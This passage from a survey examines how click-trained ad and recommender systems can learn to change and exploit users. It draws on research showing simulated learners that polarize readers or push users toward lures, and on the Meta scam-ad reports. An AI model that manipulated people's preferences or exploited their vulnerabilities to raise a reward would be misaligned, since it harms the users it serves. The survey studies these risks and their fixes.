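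In a simulator, the network trained with reinforcement learning earned an average reward of 10.96 per session, compared with 9.12 for the system Douyin was using. The same network trained without reinforcement learning earned 9.94, so a little over half of the improvement came from looking ahead. The simulation doesn't show how live users would have reacted.

The agent also looks ahead only to the end of a session, which lasted about 18 minutes on average. If an annoyed person does not open the app the next day, the reward is unaffected. Within a session, Zhao and colleagues expect the agent to insert an ad when the person is enjoying the current list and to hold back when they seem likely to leave. This would use up the goodwill of people who are enjoying the list while sparing those who are bored, much like the alternation between good and bad ads in Cai and colleagues' example.

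### A useful ad and a lure

The Douyin agent at least receives some reward when people stay. Suppose instead that the reward is one point per click and the system can plan over many visits. It can show a useful ad, which people click 5% of the time, or a lure, which they click 4% of the time. Each showing of the lure has a 10% chance of permanently changing the person. The person sees one ad per visit, and the discount factor is 0.99 per visit.

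If the system always shows the useful ad, its total discounted reward is 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × 0.05 and so on, which adds up to 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5.

Now suppose that a changed person clicks lures 12% of the time. Such a person is worth 0.12 ÷ 0.01 = 12. The value *V* of showing lures to somebody who has not changed yet is the click rate now plus the discounted value of what comes next:

*V* = 0.04 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × *V*)

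Solving this gives *V* = 1.228 ÷ 0.109, or about 11.3. If a changed person clicks every ad only 1% of the time, that person is worth 1, and *V* falls to about 1.3.

| How the lure changes people | Always the useful ad | Lures | Far-sighted choice | Short-sighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They click lures 12% of the time | 5 | 11.3 | Lure | Useful ad |
| They click every ad 1% of the time | 5 | 1.3 | Useful ad | Useful ad |

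The same learner with the same reward exploits people in one case and not in the other, only because people react differently. Changing someone takes ten showings on average, during which the system loses a tenth of a click in total. Afterwards it gains seven clicks per hundred visits. Even a learner that discounts future clicks steeply can gain this way. Lures that lead to a 12% click rate increase its total discounted reward at any discount factor above about 0.59, at which a reward three visits away counts for a fifth as much as an immediate one.

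A short-sighted system picks the useful ad in both cases because 5% is more than 4%. This protects users only if the system never shows them the lure. If it explores by choosing at random on 10% of visits, it shows the lure on 5% of visits, and half of its users will have changed after about 140 visits. In the first case, it will then show lures to everyone it recognizes as changed, because they are now more likely to click them. In the second case, it will have put half of its users off advertising without counting the loss. A far-sighted system could learn to stop experimenting with the lure.

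### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Short-sightedness is also harder to guarantee than it seems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behavior changes the data they receive later, which is the shift named in the title. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want or who its users are, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

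Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behavior even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. In the first lure case, the incentive to show lures is present for any system that counts clicks, but it stays hidden if the system is properly short-sighted. Engineers may reveal it by accident when they change the training method, even without changing the reward.

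A very simple prediction problem tests for this. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Raising the second prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, this reduces the expected squared error at the next step by 1. The designers want the learner to predict well and not to make its own task easier.

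The learner passed the test with ordinary training, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common method for tuning learning systems. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the speed of learning. In this test, it compared the learners by their error on the last step of each interval.

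Large populations of learners often failed. A learner whose second prediction happens to be above 0.5 makes its own first number easier to predict, so it tends to do well when the learners are compared, and the method copies it. The selection therefore favors learners for the later effects of their predictions, even though each learner is still short-sighted. Shorter intervals between comparisons made failure more likely because selection happened more often.

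In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now but earns it a full point at the next step, so an agent that considers only the immediate reward should never cooperate. Agents under population-based training often did. Without any selection, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents with a discount of 0 also cooperated, but only when the researchers gave them a particular start. An agent that usually cooperates has usually also cooperated one step earlier, so its records link cooperation with the reward for the earlier move, and cooperating seems about as good as not cooperating. An ad-selection system could make a similar mistake. If it mostly shows lures, most of the lure impressions in its records will come from people whom lures have already changed.

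Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. A learner that gives up some reward in one copy then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with intervals of one step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

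The remedy did not work in their simulation of a news site, which has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, the reader's interest in that topic grows. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and the mix of readers changed faster, usually until almost all visits came from one type of reader. Readers' interests also drifted faster and further.

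Better predictions alone could explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping made no significant difference. They think it does not suit this setting because the copies of the site diverge, so a good choice in one may be a bad choice in another.

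In this simulation, readers change no matter what the recommender does, so the finding is the additional drift that comes from the training method. This result held only when readers joined or left faster than their interests changed.

### Causal diagrams and a possible fix

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) looks for such incentives by diagramming the problem instead of running learners. Its *causal influence diagrams* have nodes for the system's decision, its reward and relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions.

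The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions if it can change its reward by influencing them. This is the case when the expected number of clicks would change if the user saw the same post but held the opinions that a different post would have produced. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows whether this incentive is possible. It can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through opinions to the reward, and any diagram with such a chain has the incentive for at least some choice of numbers.

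Both lure cases have the same diagram, so we can use it to see that the system could gain by changing people, but not whether the system would show the lure. The method also analyzes only one decision at a time, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a fix that diagrams of this kind suggest. Designers could reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user would then bring no extra reward. In the lure example, the predicted click rate for the lure would stay at 4% however the person changed, so even a far-sighted system would show the useful ad.

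The fix works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions, which an ordinary click model would include. If a quarter of the lure impressions in its training data went to people whom lures had already changed, the model would predict an average click rate of 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%, and the system would again select the lure. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes the related objection that the fix may not remove the incentive, depending on how the designers obtained their model of the user. On one plausible interpretation, the system would still adapt to how its recommendations influence people.

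People's interests would still change even after a successful fix. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tries a similar idea in the simulated news site. Its method lets the recommender gain by making readers more loyal, which seems a fair reward for good service, but not by changing their interests. Interests then changed less, but they did not stay fixed, because a reader's interest in a topic grows each time the topic appears, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people their favorite topics. Jiang and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations.

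### Polarizing simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a system exploits *user tampering* if its policy includes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This definition covers a far-sighted system that chooses a recommendation because it will change people's preferences, but not a short-sighted one that changes them only as a side effect of showing people what they already like.

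Kasirzadeh and Evans are skeptical about rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of a person's original tastes, because the model goes out of date. If somebody takes up an interest in politics on their own, the system will go on giving them the old recommendations. To avoid this, the model would have to follow the changes that people make for their own reasons and ignore those that the system caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this an unsolved problem.

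Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a learner that recommends 30 political posts to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a point for each click. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts out clicking 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever partisan users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

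The learner used a basic form of Q-learning, chosen because mathematicians have proved that it eventually finds the best policy. It did not know which type of user it was dealing with and saw only the clicks. With left-wing users, it learned to proceed in three stages:

- In roughly the first quarter of the posts, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing ones, which revealed the user's leanings.
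- In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them.
- In the second half, it recommended left-wing posts to users who were now much more likely to click them.

The learner did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user does not polarize, and the learner recommended centrist posts to that user. The same three stages appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

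A much cruder rule, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as more concerning, because the learner settled on polarizing people every time they retrained it, even though it had little to gain. However, the crude rule also polarizes people to some extent, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how many clicks a system would lose by avoiding polarization altogether.

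### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a publisher to forecast, before launch, how a new system would change people's preferences. Using existing records, they train a neural network to predict people's next choice from what they have seen and chosen so far, in a way that makes the network infer their current preferences. To produce the forecast, they let the new system make recommendations to the network, add the predicted choices to the history, and repeat.

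It is harder to say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues choose two benchmarks they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspicious, without trying to define a bad change. One benchmark is the preferences people had at the start. The other is the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which stands in for how their tastes might have changed without the system.

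They then ask how engaging the system's content would have been to people who still had the benchmark preferences. The penalized reward adds these two scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight. A system can still earn more by changing people, but its reward is reduced if, before the change, they would have had no interest in what they now choose.

In the simulation, each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This table gives the average totals per simulated user.

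| | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Short-sighted, penalized | Far-sighted, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to one region of the circle. Their final choices would have had no value to them under their initial preferences. The short-sighted system also moved people in that direction, but less strongly.

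The penalty kept people much closer to both benchmarks, but it cut the far-sighted system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company paid by the click would probably not accept it voluntarily.

These numbers come from systems that trained directly on the simulated people, with full knowledge of their preferences. When the researchers used the forecasting network instead, the penalty worked almost as well. The network's evaluations were less reliable. It gave the unpenalized far-sighted system a total of 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked this system below the penalized one (15.15), so its forecasts would have identified the worse system but understated how bad it was.

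Real people would be harder to forecast. The method needs a correct description of how people choose given their preferences, though it still worked fairly well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong one. It also flags welcome changes as suspect, such as a new hobby that random recommendations would never have led to. For ads, a publisher might have a better benchmark than random choice. For example, Facebook could show the same ads to its nearly ad-free group and other users for a few weeks and compare what they click.

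### Whether real people are as easy to change

The researchers designed all of these simulated users to be changeable, and they say so. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted learner would manipulate preferences, and Krueger and colleagues stress that they built drift into theirs. We therefore cannot learn from the simulations whether ads change people in this way. The simulations do show that if people can be changed this way, ordinary learning methods can discover and exploit it from clicks alone. The three-stage strategy is the clearest example, because nobody programmed the learner to provoke people.

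The same possibility arises with other models of the user. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) study a recommender that shows a menu of several items, from which a person picks one. What the person likes depends on what they picked before, with recent choices counting more. Agarwal and Brown prove that if appeal grows roughly in step with familiarity and the person's memory is long but gradually fades, the recommender can do nearly as well in the long run as if it could dictate almost any fixed mix of choices, even without knowing in advance how past choices affect tastes. However, the person in their model must pick something from every menu, while people ignore most ads.

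Research on people supports some of the assumptions. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a false news story even once made people more likely to believe it, and seeing it again increased the effect. Like the research on polarization, these experiments are about news. An advertiser would welcome a similar effect for claims about a product, but its size could be quite different, and it might not lead to more clicks.

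The best evidence about ads comes from Google's long-term studies, in which people who had seen worse ads clicked less. On average, then, Google search users reacted more like the people who turn away from all ads than like those who become attached to lures, so a system that maximizes long-term clicks could gain by showing them better ads.

An average can hide a minority who react the opposite way. Suppose that seeing lures for gambling or loans leads 5% of people to click on them more and everyone else to click on them less. The average click rate would fall, so a system that treated everyone alike would drop the lures. A system that learns about each person could show lures to the 5% and useful ads to everyone else. The learner in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation similarly inferred a user's leanings before selecting whom to provoke.

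Field experiments have not settled whether ad-selection systems change users' interests. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted and manipulative preference shifts in practice had yet to be measured. The 2026 Facebook experiment with other people's ads did not show whether interests had changed either. A publisher could test this by adapting Google's design. It would show one group more ads of a certain kind, then show both groups the same ads and check whether the first group still clicked more on that kind. It would also have to ask those users whether they welcomed the change, because a higher click rate could equally mean that they had found something useful.

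The other common objection is that real ad-selection systems are mostly short-sighted. Zhao and colleagues said in 2019 that most advertising methods treated each impression separately and maximized immediate revenue. Since then, recommendation systems have been moving toward planning for longer-term results. Carroll and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning brought significant improvements to real services at YouTube and Meta. Ads and recommended posts appear in the same feeds, so even a short-sighted ad system may serve people whose habits a far-sighted recommender has shaped. Google has also, for years, included forecasts of later clicks when judging changes to its search ads.

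### Repeated A/B tests as a far-sighted selector

Companies also select among versions of their systems through controlled experiments, or *A/B tests*. They usually launch the version that did best and start the next test from it. This resembles population-based training, with versions in place of learners, so repeated testing could in principle reward far-sighted behavior even if every version is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues do not discuss A/B tests, but the lure example shows what conditions this would require.

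Suppose one version shows everyone lures, and the other shows each person the ad they are currently most likely to click. The company assigns *people* to the versions, and each person sees one ad a day for two weeks. If changed people click lures 12% of the time, the lure version starts at a 4% click rate but overtakes the other on the third day. After two weeks it has collected 1.06 clicks per person, compared with 0.70 for the other version, so the company launches the lure version. It does so although no part of either system took later clicks into account and perhaps no engineer intended to change anyone.

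If the company assigns *pages* instead, as Bing did, the same person gets both versions. Once lures have changed that person, both versions show lures and get 12%. On people who have not changed, the lure version gets 4% and the other gets 5%, so the lure version loses the comparison. Assigning pages has the same effect as context swapping, because when one version gives up clicks at first to change people, both versions get the later gain.

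The usual two-week experiment would also miss a slower change. If each showing had a 0.5% chance of changing a person instead of 10%, the lure version would lose the test by 0.60 clicks to 0.70, even though a far-sighted learner with a discount of 0.99 would still choose lures. A company compares far fewer versions than Krueger and colleagues' tests, which used populations of up to 1,000 learners, and the people who make the final decision look at more than the click rate. Repeated A/B tests therefore probably select only weakly for elaborate strategies, such as provoking people first and pleasing them later. They could quite easily favor a crude one, such as an ad style that people quickly take up as a habit.

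Longer tests would catch more of the harm that ads do to users, but they would also give more credit to versions that make people click more. A company that assigned only pages, not users, to test versions would have less reason to worry about selecting versions that lure people into clicking. But unlike Google, it could not measure what its users had learned.

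## Ads that win clicks without serving the user (2012 to 2026)

A click shows little more than that somebody pressed on an ad. The person may have wanted the product, but they may also have touched the ad while trying to scroll, wondered how a headline would end, believed a false promise, or recognized a worry of their own in the picture. A system that counts clicks gets the same reward in each case.

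### How well clicks predict purchases

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* (2012), Dalessandro, Hook and two colleagues tested whether the people who click on ads resemble the people who buy. All four worked for m6d, a company that chose who should see banner ads for well-known brands. In each of 58 campaigns, m6d showed the ad to about 5,000 randomly chosen browsers a day for one to five months. It recorded which of them clicked, which visited the brand's website, and which bought something within seven days.

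For each campaign, the researchers trained one model to predict clicks, one to predict site visits and one to predict purchases. They then tested how often each of the three ranked a random buyer above a random non-buyer. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The click models averaged 49%. The purchase models averaged 53% and reached about 60% in the few campaigns with well over 100 purchases.

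An advertiser that showed its ad only to the fifth of people the click model rated highest would have reached 9% fewer buyers, on average, than if it had picked a fifth at random. It would have reached 21% more with the purchase model and 61% more with the site-visit model. The site-visit model did better than the purchase model because purchases were rare. About half of the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million impressions, which gave the purchase models very little to learn from.

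These were banner ads in 2011, and a person who clicks on an ad after searching for a coffee grinder is probably closer to buying than one who clicks on a banner. The models also had only crude information, such as the type of browser and visits to the 100 most common websites. Still, Dalessandro and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the result. The industry had spent years selecting ads for their click rates, and designers had responded with flashy pictures and promises of prizes, so the clicks came increasingly from people who like such things. If so, clicks had become a worse proxy because the industry was using them as the target.

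Later work suggests that clicks differ a lot in value. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, studied *dwell time*, the time between a click on an ad and the person's return to the publisher's site or app. For 40 ads on Yahoo's network, the typical dwell time was 308 seconds when the visit led to a conversion and 26 seconds when it did not. They estimated that each doubling of dwell time goes with about 23% higher odds of a conversion. This is partly because filling in an order form itself takes time. The 40 advertisers had also chosen to share their sales data, and the researchers say such advertisers are not typical.

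### Clicks by mistake

Accidental clicks are the simplest case. They happen mostly on phones, where an ad may be a few millimeters from what a person meant to tap. The person lands on the advertiser's page and goes straight back.

Networks had usually picked a fixed cutoff, such as one second or five, and treated any shorter visit as a mistake. Tolomei and colleagues instead estimated the cutoff from data. They fitted each ad's dwell times with a mixture of up to three bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The lowest curve should represent mistakes, the middle one people who looked and left disappointed, and the highest one people who stayed. In two samples from Yahoo's busiest app, 82.5% and 65.4% of the ads needed all three curves. The lowest curve was typically centered at about 2.1 seconds (1.8 on iPhones and 2.4 on Android phones).

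Yahoo could then have stopped charging for these clicks, but it would have lost revenue, and so would the apps that carried the ads. The researchers proposed a discount instead:

price of an accidental click = normal price × (share of deliberate clicks on this app ÷ share on the best app)

On one app this came to 75 cents for an accidental click that normally cost a dollar. The discount was meant to give advertisers the same return on every app, but it does so only if it applies to every click on the app, and the researchers applied it only to accidental ones. If 90% of clicks are deliberate on the best app and 67.5% on another, the advertiser gets 0.9 deliberate clicks per dollar on the best app but only about 0.73 on the other, even after the discount.

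Accidental clicks also distort the click model's predictions, because the training data counts them as signs of interest. When Tolomei and colleagues removed them from the training data, the CTR of the ads the system chose rose by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. But Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues (2023), who worked on the same advertising business after it became part of Verizon Media, report that the company did not adopt this filtering. A model trained without accidental clicks predicts too few clicks. Advertisers were still paying for the accidental ones, so the rank scores were too low.

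Their solution takes the weight of each accidental click in the training data and spreads it over impressions that got no click, with more going to those where an accidental click was likely. The model then no longer counts an accidental click as evidence that the person likes the ad, but its predictions still include the revenue, because the total number of clicks is unchanged. This raised revenue by 1.18%. It also helps users a little, since their accidental clicks no longer bring them more of the same ads. But the publisher still earns more from a layout that causes more accidental clicks, so the method gives it no reason to move the ad away from the scroll area.

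Dwell time is also often missing. If a person taps an ad by mistake and closes the app instead of returning to the publisher, the network cannot time the visit. Kaplan and colleagues found that 4.17% of clicks led to visits of under three seconds, but the company knew the dwell time for only 13% of clicks, so the true share of accidental clicks is uncertain.

### Curiosity

A headline such as "Doctors are stunned by this kitchen habit" attracts clicks by withholding information. The person clicks deliberately, finds that the page sells knives, and leaves after ten seconds. Such visits belong to the middle curve in Tolomei and colleagues' data. Yahoo does not discount them, although they may have done little for the advertiser and nothing for the user.

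In Facebook's experiment, switching off the filters against clickbait and other poor content eventually made people less active. The experiment covered posts as well as links to sites full of ads, so it does not isolate the effect of misleading ads.

The usual fix is to count what happens after the click. Chen and colleagues do this but also set a minimum total CTR, which they say is usually part of the contract between a publisher and an advertising firm. This minimum can bring the misleading ad back. Suppose one ad has a CTR of 5% and sells almost nothing, while another has a CTR of 1% and sells well. If the minimum is 2%, the system does best by showing the first ad a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Without the minimum, it would never show that ad.

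Advertisers can also increase dwell time without improving their pages, for example by spreading one paragraph over twelve screens with a "next" button on each. A person who spends four minutes on a page without finding an answer has a longer dwell time than someone who finds the right coffee grinder in one minute.

### Asking people which ads they dislike

Many apps let people hide an ad and say why. In *Predicting pre-click quality for native advertisements*, Zhou, Redi and colleagues (2016) used these reports to study the quality of *native ads*, which imitate the look of the posts or articles around them. They concluded that the rate at which people report an ad as offensive is a more reliable measure of its quality than its click-through rate. They also trained a model to recognize offensive ads from the text, the picture and the advertiser. An early version reduced such reports when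 they deployed it.

A publisher can put these reports straight into the auction. *Ad Close Mitigation for Improved User Experience in Native Advertisements* (2019) describes how Yahoo's network did this. People closed ads less often than they clicked on them, but the two rates were of the same order of magnitude. The system predicts the probability *p* that a person will close the ad, and deducts the expected cost from the rank score. If *c* is the cost that the publisher assigns to each closed ad, then:

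score = *b* × *q* − *c* × *p*

price per click = (score to beat + *c* × *p*) ÷ *q*

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 for an ad with a CTR of 0.5%, 0.2% of people close it, and the publisher sets *c* at $1. The ad's score falls from 0.5 cents per impression to 0.3. If the score to beat is 0.2 cents, the advertiser pays 80 cents per click, compared with 40 cents for an equally popular ad that nobody closes. An advertiser therefore pays more if its ad annoys people, which isn't the case in the ordinary auction. In a live test, ad closures fell by more than 20% and revenue fell by less than 0.4%.

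Stourm and Bax (2014) had analyzed such a charge theoretically in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*. They compare it to a Pigovian tax, such as a pollution tax, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. They find that publishers, viewers and advertisers can all gain, even in the short term, but advertisers gain only if enough of them compete for the space. The number of competitors needed rises with the correlation between how effective ads are and how annoying they are.

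These are the only fixes described so far that add what users say about their own experience to the reward. But few people bother to report an ad, and they are not a random sample. Bron, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering Bias in Ad Feedback Data*, point out that each ad goes to a targeted group and some people are more prone to dislike ads. If one ad is shown to people who hide one ad in 100, and another to people who hide one in 1,000, the first will seem ten times as bad even if the two are equally good. Reports also come only from people who have noticed that something is wrong, which is a serious problem for detecting fraud.

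### Scam ads on Meta

A convincing scam ad does well on most of the measures above. People click on it deliberately, stay for a long time, and often "convert" by handing over money. Few of them hide the ad, because they believe it.

The most detailed evidence on how a large company deals with such ads comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. Reuters' articles on the documents, published in November and December 2025, won a Pulitzer Prize and are reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta says the documents give a selective view that distorts its approach. The figures in the documents are estimates by Meta's staff that outsiders can't check.

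In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos, sexual services and banned medical products. A separate estimate put the scam ads that showed clear signs of fraud at $7 billion a year and 15 billion impressions a day. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true number to be lower, but he declined to give it.

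Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the software gave 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance, and its estimates were right on average, Meta would let 900 fraudsters keep advertising to avoid banning 100 honest firms. People had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

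Below the 95% threshold, Meta charged suspected scammers more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". The penalty works like the charge for closed ads, and Stone said it was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He also said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which is evidence that the penalty reduced scams and was not just a way to earn more from them. But a charge suits annoying ads better than fraudulent ones. An irritating ad may still be useful to somebody, so it makes sense to let the advertiser decide whether it is worth the extra cost. A scam harms its victims however much the advertiser pays, and the penalty goes to Meta, not to them. A fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can also afford a much higher price per click than a shop that earns $10 on a sale.

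According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the ad-selection system tries to match ads to a person's interests. Which? (2025), the British consumer organization, warned its readers that a single click could be enough. The replies from Stone that Reuters quotes do not address this point directly. The documents, as reported, do not show how many more scam ads these people saw. The effect comes from the ordinary training loop, in which a click model treats somebody who believes a false investment ad as a person interested in investments. The system can therefore single out the minority who respond to scams, as it could with lures.

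In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the highest legal risk. According to a document from November 2024, Meta's leaders decided to act only when a regulator was about to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

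Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have stopped many more of these ads. Meta earned over $18 billion from those advertisers in 2024, and calculated that about 19% of it came from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in half a year. Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to disband and had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

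Rob Leathern, who led Meta's business integrity operations until 2019 according to Fortune (2025), told Reuters that these levels were "not defensible". Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue equal about $1.8 billion a year. Enforcement would cost Meta less than that, because another ad replaces each one it removes.

Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The fall in reports is encouraging, but people do not report ads that still fool them, and they may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent people messages.

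A person who loses money to a scam ad may go on using Facebook as much as before, so Meta's self-interest did little to protect users, and the reward for selecting ads largely did not reflect their losses. In 2022, Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" user-experience problem. It concentrated on scams that impersonated celebrities and major brands, which could upset advertisers and reduce engagement.

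A British regulator had already found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, and the internal documents mention an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) into financial scam ads. After the November article, two US senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and, where appropriate, enforce the law vigorously.

### Ads that touch a vulnerability

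An honest, legal and relevant ad can still harm the person who clicks on it. For *The Distressing Ads That Persist* (2022), Gak, Olojo and Salehi interviewed people with a history of disordered eating about the weight-loss ads they saw online. Participants said the ads reinforced their low self-esteem and made them more anxious about food and exercise. Some resisted, for example by hiding the ads or avoiding the apps.

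The researchers blame three features of targeted advertising: personal data that persists after a person has recovered, an overly simple definition of relevance, and app design that encourages people to engage with what upsets them. Someone who looks up calories because of an illness leaves much the same records as someone who wants to lose a little weight before the summer, and the system can learn that the ill person clicks without detecting the illness.

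Interviews like these describe the experience but cannot establish how common it is. They also cannot show that the system picked these people out, because weight-loss ads reach many people who have never had an eating disorder. A publisher could test this by comparing how many such ads each group gets, but it would need health data that it probably should not have.

Conversion data, which helps against accidental and curious clicks, can make this problem worse. Someone with an eating disorder may well buy the diet product repeatedly. Gambling is similar, because a betting company earns most from the people who lose most. If the company sends the ad-selection system data on how much each new customer deposits, the system will target more people like the company's heaviest losers, whether or not anyone intended that.

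Such data does reach advertising companies. In September 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for sharing visitors' data with them before the visitors could accept or refuse cookies. It found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused the data to target vulnerable gamblers, but a system that learns from deposits could target them without anyone intending it.

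Hiding ads helps somewhat, because it lets people tell the publisher which topics they don't want to see. But they have to see an ad before they can hide it, and people who feel drawn to gambling ads are among the least likely to hide them.

### What the law reaches

European law is strictest about the data used to choose an ad. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as their health, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms also may not use profiling to choose ads for anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor.

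A platform is therefore not allowed to choose a weight-loss ad because its records show that somebody has had an eating disorder. The law is less clear if the system has only learned that people who watch certain videos click on such ads. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "sensitive data" broadly, to include facts that can be inferred from other data. But a click model can estimate the probability of a click without inferring a diagnosis, and perhaps nobody will ever connect that probability with an illness.

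EU consumer law bans misleading advertising, and fraud is a crime everywhere. These laws apply primarily to the advertiser, who may be untraceable. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is generally not liable for an illegal ad until it knows about the ad, and then it must act quickly. Platforms also have their own policies, but these can be narrow. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that 23% broke the company's rules, while the other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

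The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must cover their systems for selecting ads. No EU rule specifies what *reward* those systems may maximize, but this duty comes closest. In principle, a regulator could use it to ask whether giving clicks too much weight harms people, and expect the platform to change the system. But the platform makes the assessment itself, and the law gives it considerable choice of remedy.

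Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so it might apply to a learning system that found a harmful strategy by itself. However, the preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. A regulator would also have to show that the system impaired people's ability to decide, which is hard to establish from a high click rate.

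Lawmakers can also influence the reward indirectly by making platforms pay for harm. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on payment rules under which a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would owe money to the banks that compensate the victims. Some of the victims' losses would then reduce the platform's profit, so a system that maximizes profit would have to account for them. The rule would cover only fraud that somebody has already reported.

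The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover ads that are honest but still harmful. In 2025 it held a public consultation on manipulative and addictive design and on personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and it scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026.

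## Language models trained to write ads that get clicked (2023 to 2026)

An ad-selection system can only choose among the ads that advertisers give it. If no coffee grinder ad makes an exaggerated claim, the system cannot show one that does, whatever its reward. A *language model*, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can write new ads. A company can train it on the same clicks that train the selection system, and it may then produce wordings that no advertiser had thought of.

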